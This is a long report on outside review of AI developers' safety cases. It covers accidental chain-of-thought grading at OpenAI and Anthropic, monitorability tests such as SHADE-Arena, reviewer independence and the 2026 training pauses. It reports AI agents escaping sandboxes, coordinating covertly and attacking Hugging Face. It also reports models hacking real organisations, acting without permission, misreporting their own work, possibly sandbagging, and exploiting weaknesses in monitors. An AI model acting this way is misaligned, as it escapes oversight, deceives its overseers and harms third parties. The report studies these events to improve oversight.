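A figure like this could help bound the error's effect. If the part of the score from the chain of thought varies only 1/10,000 as much as the whole score, training on N trajectories should change the chain of thought about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which nothing else affected the score. A run of 100 million trajectories would then be equivalent to 10,000 such trajectories. Redwood says this rule should hold for simple versions of reinforcement learning with small learning rates, and it knows of no strong evidence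 against the rule, but it expects teams training frontier models to know much more.

OpenAI may already have had enough information to dismiss the scenario. If a model had mentioned frightening goals in 0.1% of trajectories, people or automated monitors reading the transcripts would probably have noticed. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood pointed out that OpenAI might still not have noticed if milder remarks had disappeared.

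Redwood also considered a less selective fault, in which reading the chain of thought shifted the grader's score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If this fault had done dangerous damage, Redwood would expect the monitorability score to have changed. The tests are therefore better at ruling out broad damage than a narrow omission.

### What the 80% means

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated, by personal judgement rather than calculation, that the evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models after learning of the fault.

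Such a figure is hard to use in a safety case with a numerical limit unless the reviewer also states how large her concern was to begin with. Suppose the invented company estimated 50 missed harmful acts per million tasks, and news of a similar fault raised a reviewer's estimate to 70. If new evidence removed 80% of the increase, her estimate would fall to 54, within the limit of 60. If the news had raised her estimate to 150, removing 80% of the increase would leave it at 70, which is too high.

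The 80% figure also covers only the risk from deploying the affected models. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the fault had taught these models to suppress signs of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. If so, researchers could miss evidence of misalignment, and the problem could spread to later models that learn from these models' outputs. OpenAI's further evidence did not address these harms.

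Even in the scenario, Redwood expected a monitor to still catch harmful actions, because a model that had stopped mentioning its goals would probably still reveal what it was doing when it tried to cause damage. In the invented case, claim C might therefore still hold while staff became too confident that the agent had no harmful goals. Redwood also thought that models at the time weren't capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly. The same evidence would be less reassuring about a more capable model.

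### What to assume about missing information

Redwood found that its verdict depended heavily on what it assumed about the things OpenAI had left out. It described three approaches:

- Assuming the best means supposing that the missing facts support the developer's conclusion. On this basis OpenAI's analysis looked very reasonable.
- Ignoring undefended evidence means relying only on what the developer has shown. OpenAI's case looked somewhat worse because in several places staff said that something was fine without sharing the reason. This is closest to what Redwood did.
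- Assuming the worst means supposing that the developer selected its evidence to persuade the reader. Redwood wrote that by this standard the post was "absolutely not convincing".

For example, OpenAI considered the scenario unlikely but didn't explain why. A reviewer who assumes the best accepts that judgment. One who ignores undefended evidence gives it no weight, and one who assumes the worst also wonders what else OpenAI left out.

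In a safety case the burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer should at least ignore claims the developer hasn't supported. OpenAI had itself disclosed the fault, and there was no sign that it had been dishonest. But assuming the worst is useful even with an honest developer, because it shows the reviewer which facts she is taking on trust, so she can ask for evidence.

When Redwood wrote the first version of its review, it struggled to assess key claims because OpenAI's draft lacked crucial information. OpenAI then edited its post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions and address its main criticisms. Redwood did not list the additions, so readers can't compare the original evidence with the final version. It would help if reviewers published their questions with the answers, as far as confidentiality allows.

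### Anthropic's similar error

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had exposed chains of thought in a larger share of training. The error gave its reward code, the software that computes training scores, access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. (An episode, like a trajectory, is one attempt at a task.) The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of scientific and technical tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the 8% figure is for Mythos Preview only.

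Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. Much of the company's evidence instead concerned how well the finished model could hide its reasoning, whatever the cause. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning about mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did no worse, which suggests that it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. However, this test can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

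Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model might be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling what it wrote, but that this ability was still low. Anthropic was moderately confident that its monitoring would be reliable in most situations.

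Testing the finished model is useful for a deployment decision, because a monitor that misses harmful acts is inadequate whatever the reason. It is less useful for measuring the effect of the error, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, which could explain the higher score, and the error had affected Opus 4.6 as well. Anthropic also acknowledged that its tests put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal the model acquired in training. The model might also have deliberately done badly on the tests.

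By August Anthropic took a less favourable view, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in a commentary on the company's August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He writes that the company now believed the error had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, although it saw no evidence that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful. A claim that relied on the model's chain of thought should therefore have been marked "suspended" in April. A company that took "we do not know" to mean "no effect" would have relied on the claim for four months before learning of the damage.

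The error damaged Anthropic's safety argument less than it might have damaged another company's. Anthropic had written that monitoring a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intent. Its argument relied on the weaker claim that the model probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about something without writing about it.

### What outsiders said about Anthropic

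Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) was more critical than Redwood's later review of OpenAI. It listed three incidents. The first, involving Claude Opus 4, seemed to result from Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid this kind of training. In the second, a technical error exposed chains of thought in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third was the larger error reported in April.

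Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the smaller error in Opus 4.6. It was mainly concerned about the future. If a company can't ensure that training follows its plan, outsiders have less reason to trust its safety assessments, and similar mistakes with much more powerful models could be fatal. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI. But it did not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because chains of thought were not central to the company's safety argument.

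In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this pressure, and noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that it too had accidentally graded chains of thought. Transcripts in which a model openly describes such intent are therefore weak evidence that no grader has read its reasoning, and an outside reviewer needs to check what the graders received.

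METR's follow-up questions in 2025 had helped to clear up the confusion over Opus 4. For its March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic disclosed the larger error affecting Opus 4.6 the following month. Questioning staff can reveal a disagreement among them, but finding a technical fault that none of them has noticed requires someone to inspect the training system.

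### How many samples would have revealed it

Redwood thought this inspection could have taken little effort. It estimated, in what it called wild speculation, that someone who read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have found the 8% error. It thought noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and building a fairly reliable process to prevent it should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

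The estimate is sound for an error that affects 8% of episodes, since the probability that 100 random episodes would all be clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But Anthropic's August report gave lower shares for several models, and Mowshowitz describes those shares as lower bounds. The last column of the table gives the probability, if each share were exact, that 100 random episodes would include at least one with an exposed chain of thought.

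| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding the error in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, perhaps because it counts only the exposed episodes that Anthropic later used in training. If the 0.2% for Opus 4.6 is about right, a reader of 100 samples would have missed the error about four times out of five, so Redwood was too optimistic about catching it in that model. The earlier fault in Opus 4.6, at less than 0.01%, would have turned up in such a sample at most about 1% of the time. Redwood recognised that this fault was harder to spot and suggested concentrating some checks on the most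 influential parts of training, such as the end.

An automated check can cover far more episodes. Redwood proposed changing the chain of thought in random trajectories, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the score changes. If it changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader has access to text it shouldn't.

A reviewer could adapt this check to test Redwood's scenario about OpenAI. She would insert a remark about wanting power into several thousand chains of thought and see whether the affected grader lowered its scores. A clear drop would show that the grader penalized such remarks. She would still need transcripts from early in training to learn how often the model made them.

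Even a good check may miss some sources of the error. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it had previously believed it had removed almost all of them, but then found more. Mowshowitz was therefore sceptical that Anthropic had fully fixed the problem. After the next correction, a reviewer should ask whether Anthropic fixed the sources it found, how it searched for them, and what kinds of exposure the search could have missed.

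### Retraining the model or re-testing the claim

A model keeps what it learned from a faulty grader even after the developer corrects the grader, so the most direct remedy is to go back to a version from before the fault and train again. Anthropic did this after another error, in a dataset meant to teach a model to admit bad behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, a bug caused the dataset to teach the bad behaviour as well. When researchers began a response with harmful text, the model was about twice as likely to continue it as Mythos Preview had been at a similar point in training. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but to produce the final Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still restarted training from a point before it had used the faulty dataset.

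Anthropic found that bug early. Retraining costs more when the developer finds the fault late, and if the model is already in use, the developer also has to decide what users should do in the meantime. OpenAI's rerun for GPT-5.4 Instant had the narrower purpose of finding out whether the fault had made a difference.

Retraining may not remove the damage if it came from an earlier model. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training partly with reasoning transcripts from previous Claude models, and Redwood writes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of older ones. If an older model had learned to leave out certain thoughts, its successor could learn the same habit from transcripts that lack them. An extent search should therefore include later models that learned from an affected one. A comparison between two training runs could also mislead reviewers if both runs started from the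 same damaged transcripts, because the resulting models could score equally well even though both concealed something.

Grading can also affect reasoning that the grader is never shown. If a grader rewards polished answers, the model may write more polished chains of thought too. Redwood considers it very plausible that either this spillover or inheritance from older models affected monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI did. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. It also guesses that the accidental errors are not the main cause.

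For this reason, Redwood warned against focusing too much on preventing accidental grading. Even if a reviewer establishes that the fault did no harm, the chain of thought may be unreliable for other reasons. In the invented case, the company needs to know whether its monitor catches at least 94% of harmful acts. A new test of the monitor on the current agent would answer that more directly than investigating the old grader, though the investigation could help in designing the test.

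### No condition on deployment

These reviews were not a condition for using the models. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 Thinking when it published its analysis, and Redwood does not describe a pause in the model's use or any approval that OpenAI had to obtain. Redwood's questions changed what OpenAI published about the model, but OpenAI still decided whether to keep using it.

Redwood's article on Anthropic commented on errors the company had already disclosed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR's two reviews of that report did not cover the section in which Anthropic described its chain-of-thought errors.

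Redwood would like AI companies to have a policy of seeking outside feedback on the risks of their deployments, with some accountability for whether the evidence supports their claims. Without such a policy, a company that finds another error can choose not to show anyone the evidence.

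## Independence, payment and the right to publish

A developer that agrees to an outside review can still influence what the reviewer finds and what the public learns. It may pay her, control her access to models and records, or have a say over what she publishes. She or her employer may also have personal or commercial ties to the developer. Such dependence is especially dangerous after an error, because a critical review could prolong a costly pause.

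The developer usually chooses the reviewer too. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI. If several qualified reviewers are available, a company can pick the one it expects to be most lenient, and the review will then be biased even if that reviewer is honest.

### Payment

A reviewer who hopes for more paid work has a reason not to upset her client. She can favor the client without falsifying anything, by wording a finding gently or accepting a narrow scope. The risk is greatest when her fee depends on the verdict, but it remains under a fixed fee if the client decides whether to hire her again.

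METR states that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of access, at OpenAI's expense, in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR can't spend this access on salaries, but it would struggle to replace it quickly in the middle of an investigation.

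In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated". If reviewers could not charge fees, every review would need donors willing to pay for it, and there may not be enough donors. Evaluators can also be short of staff. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

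It would be better for someone other than the developer to pay the reviewer, for example through a fund to which all developers contribute. Until such a fund exists, a developer can at least agree on a fixed fee before the work starts and pay it whatever the reviewer concludes. The managers whose work is being reviewed should have no say in whether the company hires the reviewer again.

### Accenture and other ties

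On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. These embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give similar access.

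Six days later Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, led by its AI business, Faculty, to test models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture planned to work with other developers.

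Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group under it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. If Accenture's evaluators reported a fault that made customers wary of Claude, their firm could lose revenue, even if its evaluation fee were fixed.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions:

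- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to break the condition about other business, unless the joint group is too small to be significant. Direct payment from Anthropic is compatible with the letter as long as the amount doesn't depend on the verdict. Anthropic's own criteria seem stricter. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that in October the company said evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture would not meet that standard while Anthropic pays for its work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled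 system for funding such evaluations exists yet.

Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge would help it check whether a safety case's assumptions about deployment are realistic. But a reviewer with no sales to protect should decide whether a suspended claim can be relied on again.

Nonprofit evaluators can also have ties to AI developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this does not address personal relationships. Those are hard to avoid because many of the people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier company. METR's policy is to reduce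 conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Disclosure makes a possible bias visible to readers but does not remove it. An organisation can go further by excluding from the team anyone who recently worked for the developer, holds its shares or has a close relative there. The cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend for protecting trade secrets would also help reduce bias, because a reviewer who hopes to join the developer soon has a reason to please it.

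A possible takeover also ties a reviewer to a developer. In November OpenAI signed an agreement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A safety case shouldn't cite it as independent review, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

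### Vetoes and redactions

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR ran its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR therefore asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

By 2026 reviewers could usually publish something, but their terms varied widely. The companies covered in METR's May report on four developers decided which non-public evidence it could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control. Anthropic's agreement with METR of 15 October is part of a system with three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, but Anthropic can still require redactions from those in the upper two. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons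 in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest.

| Review | Could the developer block publication? | What could it redact? | What could the reviewer say about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, May 2026 | No | Non-public evidence | Noted any that were important to its conclusions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | Stated that there were none |
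| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Not specified | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic, agreed October 2026 | No | Narrowly defined categories | Can challenge them publicly without revealing the content |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Not specified | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Can explain how they affect the conclusions |

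A veto over publication can mislead readers even if the developer never edits a review. Suppose the invented company's repaired monitor catches 93% of harmful acts, short of the 94% it needs to pass. A test on 600 new transcripts would still show a catch rate of 94% or more about 19% of the time, by chance. If the company commissioned separate tests from three reviewers, at least one would show the monitor passing about 47% of the time. The company could then publish that honest but mistaken review and veto the others.

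There is no sign that Anthropic used its veto in this way. Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's publication review and made only minor changes in response to its feedback. But readers can't see a review that a developer has vetoed. The reviewer and developer can reduce this problem by announcing the review's scope and publication date before it starts, so that people know to ask why if no report appears.

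A redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from a published review, has a narrower effect. In its November review of Anthropic, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers could tell which conclusions rested on evidence they couldn't check. A second reviewer with the same access could help by reading the unredacted version and reporting whether the redactions were necessary and whether the public version gave a fair impression.

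Some redactions protect trade secrets, but the redacted details can also be relevant to a model's risks. CNA reports that this has led to disputes between companies and evaluators. Defining the categories of permitted redactions in advance helps, because the developer can't expand them later to cover an embarrassing finding.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and about limits on access. Promptness matters because a delay can have much the same effect on a restart as a veto on publication, for example if the company restarts its agent on Monday but doesn't let the reviewer publish her objections until Friday.

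Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at the invented company tells a reviewer that he reported the shared folder in April, but she can't find the bug report. Under terms like Apollo's, if the company declined to confirm his account, she could say that it had declined and explain how this limited her conclusions, but she couldn't publish the account itself. The rule protects the company against an employee's faulty memory, but it also gives the company some control over evidence of its own mistakes.

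### The Hugging Face investigation

A developer can influence a review without editing it if it decides what the reviewer sees and whether she can do another one. METR labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments it lists up to September 2026 as partnerships with the company. The other three, done without company involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR could not do most of its work on closed models if their developers stopped cooperating.

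METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much greater access, which is some evidence that a critical reviewer can keep its access. But METR had agreed that the risk was low, so this case doesn't show what would happen to a reviewer who said that a model was too dangerous to use.

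METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how access can limit a review. METR published it on 26 August 2026 as a "brief independent investigation", separate from their inspection of OpenAI's monitoring system. They found that OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolated environment, discovered an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days. According to Business Standard's summary of the finding, hundreds of agents eventually joined in.

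OpenAI restricted the investigation to activity between 7 and 13 July and to seven questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of misconduct or how the behaviour had arisen. The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too. It initially allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then twice invited them back to examine more data and run further experiments.

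With so little time, METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged it substantially misleading. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either had done this on purpose. A reviewer could reduce the risk of being misled by also using another company's model and reading a sample of the transcripts herself.

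Critics argued that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked the result. They wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents. Others replied that OpenAI had not had to let anyone in, and that a limited outside report was much better than having only the company's own account.

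Both sides have a point. The report gave the public detailed evidence about what the agents did during the seven days it covered, including behaviour that was embarrassing for OpenAI, and it disclosed its limits so readers could take them into account. It is much weaker evidence about what the agents did outside those seven days, which is a serious gap if the aim is to find out how far the problem extended. If OpenAI cited the report as evidence that it had found the whole problem, the limited review could be worse than none, because people might stop looking.

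### What embedded evaluators may examine

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Besides Goodfire, they were:

- Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.
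- METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, which will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are brief, the evaluators have no access to Slack and can speak only to certain people, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord it had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to something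 closer to that pledge.

Apollo's four claims are still a good template for a re-verification. If OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought again, Apollo would already know which of its claims depended on the model's reasoning and would have access to some of the records needed to check them. An evaluator who arrived after the error would have to negotiate for those records while the model was paused.

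Evaluators can miss errors that nobody has written down if they are restricted from talking to staff. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, saying they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's commitment. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, which makes METR's request for private interviews more important.

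Anthropic gives its METR evaluators broader access, along with company computers and office space. They cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal after an error, because companies often ask their lawyers to direct incident investigations. Some of the resulting documents may then be privileged, including the record of who knew about the problem and when. The evaluator should at least get a list of the documents the company withheld, with the reason for each.

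These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could end one when the evaluators find something serious. A re-verification agreement should therefore last until the reviewer has published her conclusions, and require the developer to explain publicly any decision to end the review early.

### When the reviewer makes the mistake

An independent reviewer can still be wrong. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case missed serious faults in it. Redwood made a multiplication error in its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, but readers could find the error because Redwood had published its calculation.

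Reviewers can also cause harm while testing. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, disclosed an incident. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). This was separate from the four hacking incidents in the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic.

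Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check that a test environment is secure before they start. They should also tell the model which targets and actions are allowed and where the network boundary lies, and monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works. These precautions make accidents less likely, but a model that knows exactly what is forbidden may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the evaluator should record the instructions with the result.

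An error in a review can also become an error in a safety case. If the invented company cites a reviewer's test of its repaired monitor and the test is later found faulty, claim C loses its support again. The company then needs a new extent search, and the reviewer has to check her other work for the same fault. She has her own reason to describe the error narrowly, because her reputation depends on being careful.

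Someone other than the UK institute or Anthropic should check the institute's conduct. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts from the institute's test, but it would benefit if the investigation blamed the test environment, and the institute would benefit if the model were blamed. METR has the expertise, but it lists the institute among its funders and partners and also works inside Anthropic. It could take part if it disclosed those ties, but someone without them should lead the review. That person would need the institute's network settings, logs, transcripts and instructions to the model, and the right to publish the findings without approval from the institute or Anthropic.

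## Who decides today when a pause ends

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or held back models in 2026, and each company decided when its own work could start again. An outside reviewer who can publish freely may embarrass a developer that restarts a model too soon, but can't prevent the restart.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI made the first stops after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time, resuming some under new controls and holding others until further changes were made. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August,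 according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI said that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's policy page of 18 November, also puts the pause at 11 days.

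During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

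In August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that Claude had hacked real organisations. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed training its next one, as a precaution.

| What stopped | Trigger | Stated condition for resuming | Decided by | Outside check before resuming | Resumed |
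|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Hugging Face break-in | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI | None reported | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | None reported | 28 August |
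| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | None reported | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action in tests | None, since OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI | Not applicable | Not released |
| Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Claude hacked real organisations during tests | None reported | Anthropic | None reported | Training environments after several weeks; no date reported for evaluations |
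| General release of Anthropic's new advanced models, and training of its next model | No incident | Enough progress on safety | Anthropic | None reported | Training planned for January; no date for releases |

The stated conditions are too vague for an outsider to check. "More evidence of alignment" could mean one more experiment or a hundred. In the invented case, anyone with the test results can check whether the monitor meets the limit of 60 missed acts per million tasks. Confidence in the safeguards depends on who is judging them, and at OpenAI those people worked for the company that was losing money from the pause.

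OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. METR and Redwood had finished inspecting its monitoring system a week earlier, but OpenAI did not list their approval among its conditions for resuming.

### What OpenAI checked before restarting in October

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, although it could have just corrected the configuration error and restarted the next day. This was a form of extent search because it looked for other faults with the same effect. The agents found ways to break out of their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these faults before resuming.

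One of the faults, which a review limited to the original error would have missed, was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that an attacker could send malicious data to an affected system and run code on it. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

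According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that agents had no very easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, so the restart depended partly on the monitors working.

One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in those monitors could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the two organisations had not yet verified OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, when an outsider who disagreed with the decision could only ask the company to stop again.

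OpenAI also restarted while it was still reviewing its models' past activity, so it did not yet know how far the earlier problem extended. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents. It may have had a good reason to restart, since better containment would limit the harm even from a badly behaved model. But the unfinished review could still turn up evidence that the model is more inclined to cause harm than its safety case assumes. The changes OpenAI listed in its statement on the restart mostly concerned security, monitoring and shutdown rather than the model's motives.

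OpenAI's rules are clearer about starting a pause than ending one. Under the monitoring system it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI later built a shutdown system called Control Room, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. It works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each need to build their own switch.

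David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, argued that the company mostly fixes safety problems after they appear. He cited a case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A reviewer deciding whether a restart is safe should therefore ask OpenAI to stop a live run while she watches.

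### What a safety case for training must cover

Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed a more formal process in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper recommends that a company produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would apply to new runs and to those resuming after a pause. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how people approve and supervise the run, and how they investigate incidents.

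The technical part starts with training. Staff and AI agents would review the training data, and graders, who would not see the model's chain of thought, would penalise attempts to exploit a test instead of solving the task. The developer would also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which the run can't go ahead.

The developer would test containment by having saved versions of the model from the training run attack the model's sandbox and every service it could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. A live monitor would look for harmful actions and could pause the run automatically. The Indian Express adds that the developer would keep transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them later. This would be very useful in a re-verification, because a reviewer could check that she received the original transcripts.

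The named approvers are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Before they approve the run, staff would carry out a "pre-mortem", imagining that the run has gone badly and explaining why. The approvers would also need to know what risks remain and whether the team can pause the run or return to an earlier version. After an incident, investigators would look for its root cause and check whether the company detected the incident properly.

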